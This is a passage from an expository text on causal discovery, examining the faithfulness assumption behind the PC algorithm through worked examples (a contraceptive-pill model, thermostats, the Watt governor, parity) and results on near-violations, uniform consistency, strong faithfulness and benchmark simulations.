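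Because the mechanisms are separate, an investigator can find the mistake by repeating the study in different populations, which are unlikely to all produce the same cancellation. If a second study covers women who take a weaker pill, so that a is −0.3, the covariance of pill use and thrombosis becomes 0.16, and PC keeps the edge it deleted in the first study.

Weinberger defends assuming faithfulness in a single study without estimating how often it fails. The first reason is that when two parameters match, a common cause or a selection effect usually explains the match, so a model that leaves it unexplained is worse. The second is that a faithful graph implies the observed independences by its structure alone, while an unfaithful graph also needs specific parameter values. Cartwright had already objected to this second kind of reasoning, asking why a theory that gets the data from its structure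 should be more likely to be true than one that also uses parameter values. The objection seems right, but these virtues are still reasons to try the faithful graph first, even though they favour the wrong graph in the pill example.

### From zero volume to zero probability

Steel points out that the theorem depends on assuming that a set with zero volume also has zero probability. This assumption cannot hold in general. Pairs of equal numbers form a line in the plane, which has no area, so the assumption would make us certain in advance that no two quantities are ever equal. Steel finds it reasonable where each parameter still varies continuously once the others are known, and expects this in biology and the social sciences. Cartwright and Hoover object that engineers and policymakers often deliberately offset one influence with another. Steel replies that these attempts usually don't produce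 an exact balance in these fields, because other factors push the parameters away from their intended values. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, argues that the traditional defences do not apply to self-regulating systems.

In the pill model, the points where the pill has no direct effect on thrombosis (c = 0) also have zero volume. If zero volume always meant zero probability, every variable would directly influence every later one, and constraint-based search would have nothing to find. A defender of the argument must therefore first give each graph some positive probability, then spread that probability smoothly over the graph's parameters.

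With that done, the argument is very strong. Suppose the pill graph and the rival graph each have prior probability 1/2. An exact independence between pill use and thrombosis has probability 0 under the pill graph and 1 under the rival, so finding one would raise the rival's probability to 1.

The argument therefore depends on treating an absent influence as a real possibility and an exact cancellation as a coincidence. That is sensible where we can see why an influence would be absent. If two actors never meet, nothing connects one's illness to the other's, and no quantity has to take an exact value for the influence to be zero. The argument is much less convincing in a field like nutrition or economics, where almost everything may influence almost everything else a little. There, an influence of exactly zero may be as unusual as an exact cancellation.

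### Open sets and their edges

The result about dense and open sets does not repair this gap, because a dense and open set can be small. Boeken and colleagues mention a standard example. Remove the middle quarter of the interval from 0 to 1, then an interval of length 1/16 from the middle of each remaining piece, then 1/64 from the middle of each of the four pieces left, and so on forever. The removed intervals form a dense and open set, but their total length is only 1/2. The remaining points contain no interval, yet a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 lands on one of them half the time. This does not matter for models with finitely many parameters, since their unfaithful parameter values also have zero volume. For distributions in general, there is no standard volume, so calling faithfulness "typical" in this sense does not tell us how probable it is.

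Openness also guarantees only that each faithful distribution is some distance from the nearest unfaithful one, and that distance can be tiny. If the direct effect of the pill were 0.41 instead of 0.4, faithfulness would hold, but the correlation between pill use and thrombosis would be less than 0.01, and a study of a thousand women would almost certainly miss it. Steel's bathtub example has the same weakness. Two children will never keep the water exactly level, but if they are about the same size, a casual observer may not notice that they have changed places. Although the surface c = −ab has no volume, the layer of points close to it does. Meek took the theorem itself to suggest that the interesting questions for anyone working from data concern near-violations.

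## Near-violations and the amount of data needed

The zero-volume argument concerns exact cancellation, but no sample can distinguish an exact independence from a sufficiently weak dependence. PC deletes an edge whenever a test fails to detect a dependence, so a near-violation of faithfulness, meaning a dependence too weak to detect with the data at hand, leads it to the same wrong graph as an exact violation.

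### A direct effect of 0.42 instead of 0.4

Suppose the pill's direct effect on thrombosis is 0.42 instead of 0.4, and nothing else in the example changes. The covariance of pill use and thrombosis is then 0.42 − 0.40 = 0.02. Thrombosis has variance 1.64, so the correlation is 0.02/√1.64, or about 0.016. Faithfulness holds, and PC would keep all three edges if it were given a correct list of independences.

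At the 5% level, the usual test rejects independence if the sample correlation is more than about 1.96/√n away from zero, where n is the number of women. The sample correlation exceeds this threshold about half the time when the threshold equals the true correlation of 0.0156, which happens when n is (1.96/0.0156)², or about 16,000. With 1,000 women, the chance of detecting the correlation is about 8%, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms when there is no correlation.

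| Direct effect | Correlation of pill use and thrombosis | Women needed for an even chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.078 | 630 |
| 0.42 | 0.016 | 16,000 |
| 0.41 | 0.0078 | 63,000 |
| 0.402 | 0.0016 | 1.6 million |
| 0.4 | 0 | no number is enough |

When a study fails to detect this tiny correlation, the error is as large as under exact cancellation. PC's graph shows no effect of pregnancy on thrombosis, although each unit of P adds 0.8 to T.

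The same data contain strong evidence against this graph. Among women with the same value of P, the correlation between pill use and thrombosis is 0.35, and a study of about 30 women would have an even chance of detecting it. PC never runs that test, because it has already deleted the edge. Knowing the time order would also solve the problem. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) point out in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that someone who knows the order of the three variables only has to test whether each coefficient is zero, a standard problem that does not involve faithfulness.

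### Pointwise and uniform consistency

Statisticians call a procedure consistent if its errors disappear as the sample grows. Consistency has a weaker and a stronger version, and both allow a causal procedure to answer "no conclusion" without counting that as an error.

- A procedure is *pointwise consistent* if, for each distribution that the assumptions allow, the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero as the sample grows.
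- It is *uniformly consistent* if the highest probability of a wrong answer, over all those distributions at once, approaches zero. For distributions with a real effect, the definition counts only effects above some minimum size, which can be as small as we like.

Under pointwise consistency, a large enough sample size exists for each possible state of the world, but that size depends on the true state, which the investigator does not know. Under uniform consistency, one sample size is large enough for every state. In the pill example, PC is only pointwise consistent, because for any sample size, some direct effect is close enough to 0.4 to make PC err.

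An ordinary test of correlation also misses very small correlations, but it is uniformly consistent because uniform consistency only requires detecting correlations of at least a minimum size. Causal inference is harder because the correlation can be tiny even when the effect is large.

### Why faithfulness gives no uniform guarantee

No cleverer procedure can remove this difficulty, as Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) proved in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*. In one of their examples, X is the number of cigarettes someone smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z stands for all the common causes of the two, which nobody has measured. Each variable has variance 1, and

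X = aZ + noise

Y = bX + cZ + noise

The covariance of X and Y is b + ac. If a = 0.9, c = −0.8 and b = 0.72, it is zero although smoking has a large effect. Faithfulness rules out this case, so an investigator who assumes it can conclude from the independence of X and Y that smoking does not cause the disease. If X and Y are dependent, either smoking or Z could be responsible, and the answer has to be "no conclusion". Applied to this example, the proof runs roughly as follows:

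1. A useful procedure must eventually settle on "no effect" for some distribution, and X and Y must be independent in that distribution.
2. For any sample size, choose a value of b slightly above 0.72. The resulting distribution is faithful.
3. If b is close enough to 0.72, samples of that size from this distribution look almost exactly like samples in which X and Y are independent. The procedure therefore answers "no effect" almost as often.
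4. That answer is wrong, because the effect is still about 0.72. So the worst-case probability of error never falls towards zero.

With b = 0.7201, for example, the correlation is 0.0001, and a study would need about 384 million people to have an even chance of detecting it. The argument applies however the procedure works, whether it is a significance test, a Bayesian method or a method that scores whole graphs. Uniformly consistent tests do exist if the investigator has measured Z, which takes finitely many values in the theorem, or if a lottery decides who smokes.

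Hidden causes are not essential to the problem. An unknown time order is enough, as Zhang and Spirtes (2012) explain in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, originally a 2003 paper. Their main example has the same graph as the four-variable pavement example. A linear version, which treats all four variables as continuous, shows the difficulty:

Wet = Rain + Pipe + noise (variance 1)

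Slip = Wet + noise (variance 1)

Rain and Pipe are independent with variance 1. The following system, in which slipping makes the pavement wet, has exactly the same distribution if the noise is normal:

Slip = Rain + Pipe + noise (variance 2)

Wet = ½ Rain + ½ Pipe + ½ Slip + noise (variance ½)

Faithfulness excludes the second system, because its graph does not imply that Rain and Slip are independent given Wet. But if the effects of Rain and Pipe on Slip are 1.001 instead of 1, the second system is faithful too, and PC would need tens of millions of cases to detect the difference. So there is no uniform guarantee even for the arrow from Wet to Slip, which PC and FCI both recover from a correct list of independences.

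A Bayesian can answer that such near-cancellations are improbable, so the worst case is a poor guide. Robins and colleagues report that causal search procedures converge on the truth under any fixed, smooth prior that gives the true graph some probability. If the prior can change with the sample size, convergence depends on how probable confounding is relative to that size.

In the pill example, suppose the pill graph and the rival graph are equally probable beforehand, and each coefficient in the pill graph is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. A study of 1,000 women finds no significant correlation between pill use and thrombosis. That result has a probability of 95% under the rival graph and about 7% under the pill graph, so it favours the rival by about 13 to 1. With a million women, the ratio would be about 420 to 1. Odds of 13 to 1 are good evidence about a single pair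 of variables, but a search that runs thousands of tests will encounter many cases where the less likely graph is the true one.

### Strong faithfulness

Zhang and Spirtes restore the uniform guarantee by strengthening the faithfulness assumption. They consider linear models with normal noise, where X and Y are independent given Z exactly when their partial correlation given Z is zero. The partial correlation is the correlation that remains after controlling linearly for Z. The investigator fixes a number λ between 0 and 1 in advance. A distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a causal graph if, whenever Z does not d-separate X from Y, their partial correlation given Z is larger than λ in absolute value. Setting λ to 0 would give ordinary faithfulness. The pill example with a direct effect of 0.42 meets the condition for λ = 0.01 but not for λ = 0.1.

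Under strong faithfulness, a sample large enough to detect a partial correlation of λ is large enough to detect every dependence that the graph allows. Since a given set of variables requires only finitely many tests, existing constraint-based algorithms become uniformly consistent without any changes. However, the assumption is very restrictive because it rules out weak causes, such as a drug with a small but real effect.

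Zhang and Spirtes also propose a milder assumption, the k-Constraint, which allows weak arrows. It requires the partial correlation between two variables to be at least k times the direct effect of one on the other for every conditioning set, so a small correlation indicates a small direct effect. They suggest that social scientists implicitly assume something like this when they drop statistically insignificant variables from a regression they interpret causally. The pill example violates the constraint for any k above about 0.05. Under the k-Constraint, PC must be modified to return "no conclusion" when the correlations it uses to find a collider are too weak.

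### The guarantee for many variables

In 2007, Markus Kalisch and Peter Bühlmann used strong faithfulness to show that the PC algorithm can work even when there are far more variables than cases. Spirtes and Zhang (2014) list the conditions for this result in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*. The data must be normally distributed and faithful to the graph. The number of variables may grow as any fixed power of the sample size n, but the largest number of neighbours of any variable must grow more slowly than n. No partial correlation may come arbitrarily close to 1, and the weakest nonzero one may shrink only slowly as n grows. If the number of neighbours stays bounded, this weakest correlation must shrink more slowly than 1/√n.

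Uhler and colleagues put the required λ at about √(q × log p / n), where p is the number of variables, q is the largest number of neighbours any variable has, and n is the number of samples. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on yeast data with 5,361 genes and 63 samples. If no gene had more than three neighbours, λ would be about 0.64, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee would then apply only if every relevant dependence among these genes were at least about that strong, so it offers little support for the graphs that PC found.

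A procedure can still be useful without a guarantee. Spirtes and Zhang note that Maathuis and others successfully applied such procedures to biological data in 2010, and that experiments confirmed some of the causal conclusions.

### How many models satisfy strong faithfulness

Uhler and colleagues measured how demanding strong faithfulness is. They considered linear models with normal noise of variance 1 and drew each coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1, so each model is a point in a cube with one dimension per arrow. In the cube for the three-variable pill graph, the models that violate faithfulness lie on three planes and three curved surfaces, all passing through the centre. Strong faithfulness also excludes models close to these six surfaces, so it rules out a layer around each one. The layer around c = −ab, for example, contains the models in which c is within about λ√(1 + b²) of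 −ab. For λ = 0.01, the six layers together fill about 6% of the cube.

Larger and denser graphs have more surfaces, and more complicated equations describe them. Such surfaces can curve more and so take up more of the cube. Uhler and colleagues prove a general upper limit on the excluded share, but it contains constants that they cannot calculate. They therefore derive minimum shares for three families of graphs:

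- In a *tree*, all arrows lead away from one starting variable and there is exactly one route to each of the others.
- In a *ring*, the edges form a single closed loop if we ignore their directions, as in the pill graph.
- In a graph with *parallel routes*, one variable influences all the intermediate variables, and each of these influences one final variable. The pill example with the clotting chemical has this form, with two intermediates.

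| Graph with p variables | Minimum share that fails | p = 10, λ = 0.001 | p = 10, λ = 0.01 | p = 10, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1) | 0.9% | 8.6% | 61% |
| Ring | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2) | 4.5% | 37% | 99% |
| Parallel routes | 1 − (1 − λ)^((p − 2)(2^(p − 3) + 1)) | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In a tree, at most one path connects any two variables, so effects along different paths cannot cancel, and near-violations of faithfulness arise only from weak arrows. Near-violations are common in graphs with parallel routes between variables because conditioning on different sets of intermediate variables leaves different combinations of routes open, and the effects along each combination can cancel.

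Uhler and colleagues then simulated random graphs with 3, 5 and 10 variables. They tried 5 to 10 densities for each number of variables and generated 10,000 graphs with random coefficients at each density. They computed every partial correlation in each model and counted the model as failing if the smallest nonzero one fell below λ. Among sparse graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, nearly all the models failed for λ = 0.1, about 90% for λ = 0.01 and about 70% for λ = 0.001. The share that failed rose with density, and also with the number of variables when the average number of neighbours stayed the same. Detecting a correlation of 0.001 with even odds takes about 3.8 million cases. Even with that much data, about 70% of these small, sparse models contain at least one dependence that a test would miss at least half the time.

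These shares are not error rates, because a model fails if even one of its partial correlations is too small, and PC doesn't need all of them. A ten-variable model has up to 11,520 (45 pairs, each with 256 conditioning sets). In a long chain, for example, the first and last variables may be almost uncorrelated, but PC is right to delete the edge between them. Uhler and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the dependences that PC essentially needs, mainly those between neighbours. For rings with ten variables and λ = 0.01, the minimum share fell from 37% to 17%. The minimum shares for trees and parallel routes did not change, and random ten-variable graphs failed only slightly less often.

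They also tested whether weak arrows caused the failures by excluding coefficients smaller than 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. Failures became much less common in trees and somewhat less common in rings, but hardly changed in parallel routes or dense random graphs, where large effects can cancel each other. The results also depend on the uniform distribution of coefficients. Because all the surfaces meet at the centre of the cube, a distribution that favours small coefficients would produce more failures, and one that favours large coefficients would produce fewer.

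These results limit the practical value of Kalisch and Bühlmann's theorem. The theorem allows the number of variables to grow as any power of the sample size. But if coefficients are uniformly distributed, the share of models that fail its strong faithfulness condition can shrink to zero only if the number of variables grows more slowly than √(n/log n) for trees with a bounded number of neighbours, and more slowly than log n for parallel routes. Methods that choose a graph by penalized maximum likelihood need a different condition on the size of the coefficients instead of strong faithfulness, and Uhler and colleagues leave open which condition is harder to meet.

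### The limits of conditional independence tests

For linear models with normal noise, good tests of conditional independence exist, and the only problem is that some dependences are weak. Without such assumptions, no test of conditional independence for continuous variables can be both generally valid and useful. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that if a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, it detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time, however large the sample. Ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5% of the time would work just as well.

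The example of treatment records hidden in the twentieth decimal place of blood pressure shows why. Hiding the records makes treatment and recovery independent given blood pressure in a population where they were dependent. A test that is valid for every distribution may reject independence in this altered population at most 5% of the time. Unless the test uses the twentieth decimal place, its results are almost the same in the original population. If it does use that place, the records could be hidden in a later one. So the test also rejects independence at most about 5% of the time in the original population.

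Practical tests avoid this by assuming that the relations between variables are reasonably smooth, so they are valid only where that is true. Robins and colleagues conclude more generally from earlier results of this kind that investigators need prior knowledge, such as how smooth the relations are, to have a uniformly consistent test of whether a treatment works. They would need it even if they had measured everything that came before the treatment and its outcome.

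### Dense graphs and standardized variables

Uhler and colleagues counted the models that come close to a violation, but not the resulting errors. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) provide evidence on errors. They simulated linear systems, mostly with 50 variables and 1,000 cases, and generated 50 random graphs for each setting. They counted how many edges someone would have to add, delete or reverse to correct each algorithm's output.

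One of the algorithms, FLOP, searches for the graph with the best score, which rewards fit and penalizes extra arrows. It uses only the variances and covariances of the data, so near-cancellations can mislead it as they mislead PC. With an average of four parents per variable, FLOP made fewer errors than DirectLiNGAM, which infers the causal order from the shape of non-normal noise. As the graphs became denser, FLOP's accuracy fell rapidly while DirectLiNGAM's stayed fairly stable.

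Searching longer did not solve the problem, because with an average of 16 parents per variable, FLOP increasingly found wrong graphs that scored at least as well as the true one. Kugler and colleagues suggest that the reason is violations of strong faithfulness, since a variable's partial correlation with each parent tends to weaken as the number of parents grows. For example, if an effect is the sum of several independent causes and noise, all with variance 1, its correlation with each cause is 0.71 when there is one cause and 0.30 when there are ten. This explanation is plausible, but denser graphs also have more coefficients to estimate from the same 1,000 cases, which may account for part of the decline.

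In nonlinear systems, too, the share of strong-faithful distributions seems to fall as graphs become denser, a result that Kugler and colleagues attribute to Olko and others (2025).

The simulations also show how much such comparisons depend on the chosen graphs. FLOP can only identify a Markov equivalence class, so the experimenters picked a graph from the class at random. This reduced accuracy only slightly on their random graphs, where the classes were small. For a 50-variable chain without colliders, the class contains 50 graphs. FLOP found the skeleton, but the edge directions depended on the random choice, and DirectLiNGAM did better. DirectLiNGAM failed when the noise was close to normal, which did not affect FLOP.

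Standardization causes a more subtle problem. In most simulated data, variances increase along the causal order because each variable adds its own noise to what it receives from its parents. An algorithm can then find the order by sorting the variables by variance, which would fail on real data if the variances depended on arbitrary units of measurement. Standardizing the finished data removes this clue and leaves the correlations unchanged. Some benchmarks instead standardize each variable during the simulation, before it influences the next one, which changes the correlations. In a chain of ten variables with coefficients of 1 and noise of variance 1, the ninth and tenth variables normally have a correlation of 0.95. If each variable is standardized before it is passed on, the correlation is 0.71.

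Kugler and colleagues found that this kind of standardization shrinks the implied coefficients, which brings the models closer to violating faithfulness. FLOP did slightly worse on data standardized this way in graphs with 50 variables and an average of eight parents per variable. Kugler and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers can only exchange one artefact for another.

### Benchmarks that violate faithfulness deliberately

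Other researchers build violations into their simulations. In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) compared twelve algorithms under violations of eight assumptions, including faithfulness. They ran more than 70,000 experiments on graphs of 10, 20 and 50 variables, with 2,000 cases in each data set. Algorithms that find a graph by continuous optimization, such as NOTEARS, were robust in the commonly used scenarios, except on standardized data.

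That exception is a reason for caution about the other results. Kugler and colleagues cite work by Reisach and others showing that NOTEARS implicitly exploits the increase in variances. If so, its robustness to unfaithful data may come partly from a pattern that is unrelated to independences and may be absent from real data.

*TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) tests algorithms for time series, such as daily measurements of several quantities, and makes each violation gradually more severe. The study covers ten algorithms and 33 kinds of violation in about 30 million runs. Three kinds concern faithfulness:

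- One variable influences another both directly and through a third, all at the same time step, and the experimenters move the coefficients step by step towards full cancellation.
- The same cancellation is spread over time. The direct influence takes two steps, and the indirect one takes one step to reach the third variable and another to reach the target.
- Nothing cancels, but the experimenters shrink all the influences towards zero.

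Gradual violations resemble what investigators face more closely than a single, exact violation does, because the important question in practice is how close to cancellation a system can come before an algorithm fails. The algorithms differed in which of the 33 violations they could handle, and combining several algorithms tended to make the results more robust.

The cancellation that is spread over time should be easier to detect than the simultaneous one. Causes come before their effects, so an algorithm can test the direct influence while controlling for the third variable at the intermediate step. In the pill example, controlling for pregnancy in this way raises the correlation between pill use and thrombosis from 0.016 to 0.35. But an algorithm that first tests each pair without controls, as PC does, would still delete the edge.

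## Feedback, regulation and deterministic relations

The argument that faithfulness fails only by coincidence assumes that nothing has adjusted a system's parameters to one another. Regulators such as thermostats, cruise controls and sweat glands constantly adjust one influence to offset another. While they work, causes can be almost uncorrelated with their effects because of how the system is built.

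### A thermostat in numbers

Suppose each kilowatt of heating keeps a house 5°C warmer than the air outside. Every ten minutes, a thermostat compares the indoor temperature with a target of 20°C and changes the heater's output by 0.2 kilowatts for each degree of difference:

indoor = outdoor + 5 × heater

new heater = old heater + 0.2 × (20 − indoor)

When it is 5°C outside, the heater runs at 3 kilowatts and the house is at 20°C. If the outdoor temperature drops to 4°C, the house cools to 19°C, the thermostat raises the output to 3.2 kilowatts, and the house returns to 20°C. The heater always runs at the output that would have kept the house at 20°C in the weather ten minutes earlier, so the indoor temperature differs from 20°C only by the latest change in the weather. If the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 5°C over the winter and its ten-minute changes have a standard deviation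 of 0.2°C, the indoor temperature has a standard deviation of only 0.2°C.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a similar controller in continuous time. Its output changes at a rate proportional to the error, meaning the gap between the controlled variable and its target. A randomly drifting disturbance pushes the controlled variable about, as the weather does in the thermostat example. The correlations in the two systems are almost the same:

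| Pair | Causal link | Thermostat | Kennaway's controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance (outdoor temperature) and controlled variable (indoor temperature) | direct | 0.02 | 0.043 |
| Output (heater) and controlled variable | direct, in both directions | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and output | only through the controlled variable | −0.999 | −0.999 |

A 50% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.02 requires about 9,600 independent readings, and readings taken ten minutes apart are far from independent. With less data, PC would delete both edges to the indoor temperature and keep only the edge between the weather and the heater, even though the heater has no outdoor sensor.

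### Why more data does not help

Kennaway regards correlations below about 0.05 in these simulations as indistinguishable from zero, because two unrelated drifting series of the same length typically have a correlation of about 0.02 by chance. In a longer run, the correlation of 0.043 would be distinguishable from zero. It equals the standard deviation of the controlled variable divided by that of the disturbance, so it shrinks as the controller improves but is never exactly zero.

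The output, however, is uncorrelated with the controlled variable. The output is a running total of past errors, so the error is the output's rate of change. A quantity that fluctuates within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change, because over time it passes through each level as often on the way up as on the way down. This holds however strongly the controller reacts, as long as it is stable.

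With unlimited data, PC would therefore find the output and the controlled variable independent, but both dependent on the disturbance. It would make the disturbance a collider, so its graph for a thermostat would show the heater and the indoor temperature as causes of the weather. Kennaway concludes that data from such systems are faithful to some causal graph, but never to the true one.

Controlling for the disturbance would reveal the heater's influence, but only if the investigator could measure the whole disturbance. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the observer measures 90% of the disturbance's variance. The sum of the output and the measured disturbance correlates at only 0.13 with the controlled variable, even though the sum of the output and the whole disturbance equals it exactly.

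Kennaway also describes a failure that involves a single arrow. The current through a capacitor is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage across it, so if someone varies the voltage smoothly and at random, voltage and current are uncorrelated. Frequent readings would reveal the connection, since the current depends on how the voltage changes from one moment to the next, but readings far enough apart show no trace of it.

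Experiments can mislead too. A candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, and someone unaware of the thermostat might look for a way the furnace detects candles. Kennaway recommends a test devised by the psychologist William Powers, in which the experimenter disturbs a variable that should respond and checks whether it stays the same. If it does, and something else changes in the opposite direction, a control system is probably at work.

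### Evolution, planning and balanced parameters

Control systems need not be man-made. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, gives three reasons to expect violations in biology:

- The zero-volume theorem does not tell us which systems scientists will study. Rational numbers also have zero volume among the real numbers, yet people use them constantly, because nobody picks numbers at random from a line.
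- Evolution favours balance. Organisms whose internal state followed every change in their surroundings tended to die early, so balanced parameters became common among the survivors.
- Data can contain an independence that the system lacks. If a system recovers from a disturbance within 50 milliseconds and an instrument takes readings every 500, the data will not show the recovery. To catch it, an investigator would need to know what to disturb and when, which requires the causal graph she is looking for.

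Andersen's main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides. They can seal themselves off from the water, and two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells work together to regulate sodium and potassium. Andersen concludes that internal and external salinity are independent over the range the animals normally encounter. However, the physiological study Andersen quotes reports that the concentrations of both ions fall in less salty water and rise in saltier water. The example therefore shows only that regulation weakens the dependence.

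In 2006 Steel had named two conditions under which such balancing should be expected. *Selection* is a process that pushes parameters towards values that cancel, and *homogeneity* is the absence of other factors that disturb them. Together they make near-violations of faithfulness probable, but neither is enough alone. Suppose a city improves its roads, which makes driving safer but also encourages speeding, and then hires just enough police to offset the extra deaths. The planners' decisions are a form of selection, but homogeneity is missing because changes in traffic and drivers' habits keep upsetting the balance.

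Steel finds both selection and homogeneity in gene knockout experiments, in which biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. Often a second gene compensates and the animal seems unaffected. Natural selection may have favoured this backup, and laboratories make the animals homogeneous by breeding nearly identical ones in standard conditions.

Steel's reply works well against a policy that someone sets once, but less well against feedback, which corrects for disturbed parameters. Suppose better insulation means that each kilowatt warms the house by 6°C instead of 5°C, and the thermostat's rule stays the same. If successive changes in the weather are unrelated, the standard deviation of the indoor temperature rises only from 0.200°C to about 0.204°C. It stays below 0.34°C for any warming effect between 1°C and 9°C per kilowatt. In the pill example, by contrast, a 20% increase in the effect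 of pregnancy on thrombosis would change the covariance between pill use and thrombosis from 0 to −0.08. Near-violations caused by feedback therefore occupy a large part of the parameter space and do not require homogeneity.

### The Watt governor

Weinberger (2023) argues that philosophers have misrepresented regulation by drawing it as two paths that cancel. The main example is the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine spins a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When it slows down, the arms drop and open the valve.

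If we represent the speed at each moment by a separate variable, this loop becomes an acyclic graph that runs forwards in time. A brief jolt to the workload changes the speed at the next moment, which changes the speed at the moment after that, and so on, but after a hundred steps the governor has removed the effect. Weinberger classifies this as a failure of transitivity, in which every link in a chain is a real influence but the first variable is uncorrelated with the last. The usual defence of faithfulness is that the effects along two separate routes are unlikely to cancel exactly, but this failure doesn't require two routes to cancel. Similarly, a pendulum with friction comes to rest in the same place however someone pushed it.

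A linear version of this comes close to violating faithfulness. If 90% of any deviation in speed remains after each step, about 0.00003 (0.9¹⁰⁰) of the jolt's effect remains after a hundred steps. The dependence never quite disappears, so faithfulness strictly holds. But if similar jolts arrive at every step, an investigator would need about 29 billion independent runs for an even chance of detecting the effect of the first one. If only 80% or 50% remained after each step, the investigator would need even more runs.

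Weinberger does not regard this as a problem for causal inference, because different causal claims are true at different time scales. Turning on an oven warms a thermostat-controlled room for a few minutes but does not affect its long-run temperature, so a long-run model is correct to omit the arrow from oven to temperature. Weinberger also suggests that we can describe the world in terms of a few separate causes only because feedback keeps most small disturbances from spreading.

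### What a slow model leaves out

*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger 2025) corrects the standard account of the governor, which Weinberger's 2023 paper had largely followed. The governor matches steam supply to workload, but it does not hold the engine's speed constant. A heavier load needs more steam, the valve opens further only if the arms hang lower, and the arms hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. Lasting changes in workload therefore affect speed, though weakly, so the dependence would be detectable in a large enough data set. A car's cruise control can return to exactly the set speed because it adds up past errors, as Kennaway's simulated controller does.

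Weinberger uses a bathtub to explain how causal models change with the time scale. Suppose water runs in at 10 litres a minute and the drain lets out 0.5 litres a minute for each centimetre of depth. The depth settles at 20 cm, where inflow and outflow are equal. If someone doubles the drain's size, the outflow jumps to 20 litres a minute, but the water then falls to 10 cm and the outflow returns to 10 litres a minute. In readings taken once an hour, drain size is therefore independent of outflow. The graph for these readings has an arrow from inflow to outflow but none from drain size to outflow, and it correctly predicts the long-run result of changing either the inflow or the drain.

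The same graph fails if someone holds the depth at 30 cm with a hose. The original drain then lets out 15 litres a minute, although the graph implies that depth does not affect outflow. Weinberger reports that Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020) conclude in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* that such graphs lack an obvious causal interpretation. Weinberger replies that the graphs are valid as long as nobody fixes a variable that the feedback loop needs to adjust.

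This defence works for someone who already understands the faster process. An investigator who runs PC on hourly readings gets only the slow graph, and Weinberger concedes that this graph does not show which interventions would make it fail. So models at different time scales can all be correct, but an investigator needs to know how quickly the system recovers to tell which one the data support.

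### Effects that change sign

*When Dependence Disappears* (2026) describes another way a system's dynamics can hide causes. In many nonlinear systems, the effect of one variable on another depends on the state of the whole system and may change sign. Data collected over a long period average over these states, so positive and negative effects can cancel out.

The two effects in the paper's predator–prey example have the same sign, since predators hold back the growth of prey and prey recover when predators decline. Rain and crops are a clearer illustration. Suppose each unit of rain above the average adds 1 unit to growth when the soil is dry and subtracts 1 when it is waterlogged, and rainfall is unrelated to the state of the soil. If the soil is dry half the time and waterlogged the other half, rain and growth are uncorrelated.

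The paper argues that this needs no fine-tuning, because it results from how the system moves between states. That seems true of the weakening of the correlation but not of its disappearance. If the soil is dry 60% of the time, each unit of rain adds 0.2 units to growth on average. With a variance of 1 for both rainfall and the noise in growth, the correlation is 0.14, and a test on about 190 independent cases would have an even chance of detecting it. Even when the correlation is exactly zero, rain and growth are not independent, since growth varies more when rainfall is far from average. A test for correlation misses this dependence, but a more general test could find it.

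Recording the state of the soil would solve the problem, but investigators often do not know which state matters. The paper finds that adding time lags to the graph helps only partly, and recommends convergent cross mapping instead. If rain affects growth, the history of growth should contain traces of the rain. The method finds times when growth had followed a similar course and checks whether rainfall was also similar at those times. It can fail when the data are noisy, the series is short, or both variables follow a shared cycle such as the seasons.

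### Parity and determinism

If the records contain only whether rainfall was heavy or light, whether the soil was wet or dry, and whether the crop did well, the example has the same structure as the two fair coins and the bell that rings when they match. The two coins together determine whether the bell rings, but neither alone gives any information about it. Even a randomized experiment on one coin would show no average effect on the bell.

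This kind of dependence is called parity, and people build it deliberately. An electrician can wire a staircase light so that flipping the switch at either end always changes it. If each switch is up half the time, the light is independent of each switch alone. As with the coins, the independence is exact only if the switches are balanced. But with more switches, the light's dependence on any one of them shrinks quickly even when none is balanced. If each switch is up 60% of the time, the position of any one changes the probability that the light is on by 0.2 when there are two switches, but by only 0.2³ = 0.008 when there are four.

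Determinism alone also breaks faithfulness, as with the chemical factory's perfect records. Suppose a hospital gives a drug in wards 1 to 3 and not in wards 4 to 6, and the wards are otherwise alike. Treatment does not vary within a ward, so treatment and recovery are independent given ward. Ward and recovery are also independent given treatment. PC therefore deletes both edges to recovery, and its graph shows nothing affecting recovery, however well the drug works. Steel is not troubled by such cases, because biology and social science mostly deal with noisy relations. An investigator can also easily notice that one recorded variable determines another and drop one of them.

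### What feedback does to the Markov condition

Feedback also affects the Markov condition, because the theorem that derives it from independent noise assumes that there are no cycles. Suppose that union strength U affects wages W, the price of oil O affects consumer prices P, and wages and prices affect each other:

W = U + ½P + noise

P = O + ½W + noise

U, O and the two noise terms are independent. The local Markov condition fails. The parents of W are U and P, and O is not a descendant of W, so the condition implies that O and W are independent given U and P. But if we know consumer prices, learning that oil was expensive suggests that wages were lower, because oil accounts for more of the price level and wages for less.

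Spirtes (2013) shows this for a graph of the same shape in *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models*, a paper from 1995. Spirtes also proves that d-separation remains valid in every linear system with independent noise, with or without cycles. Here d-separation implies that U and O are independent, both unconditionally and given W and P together.

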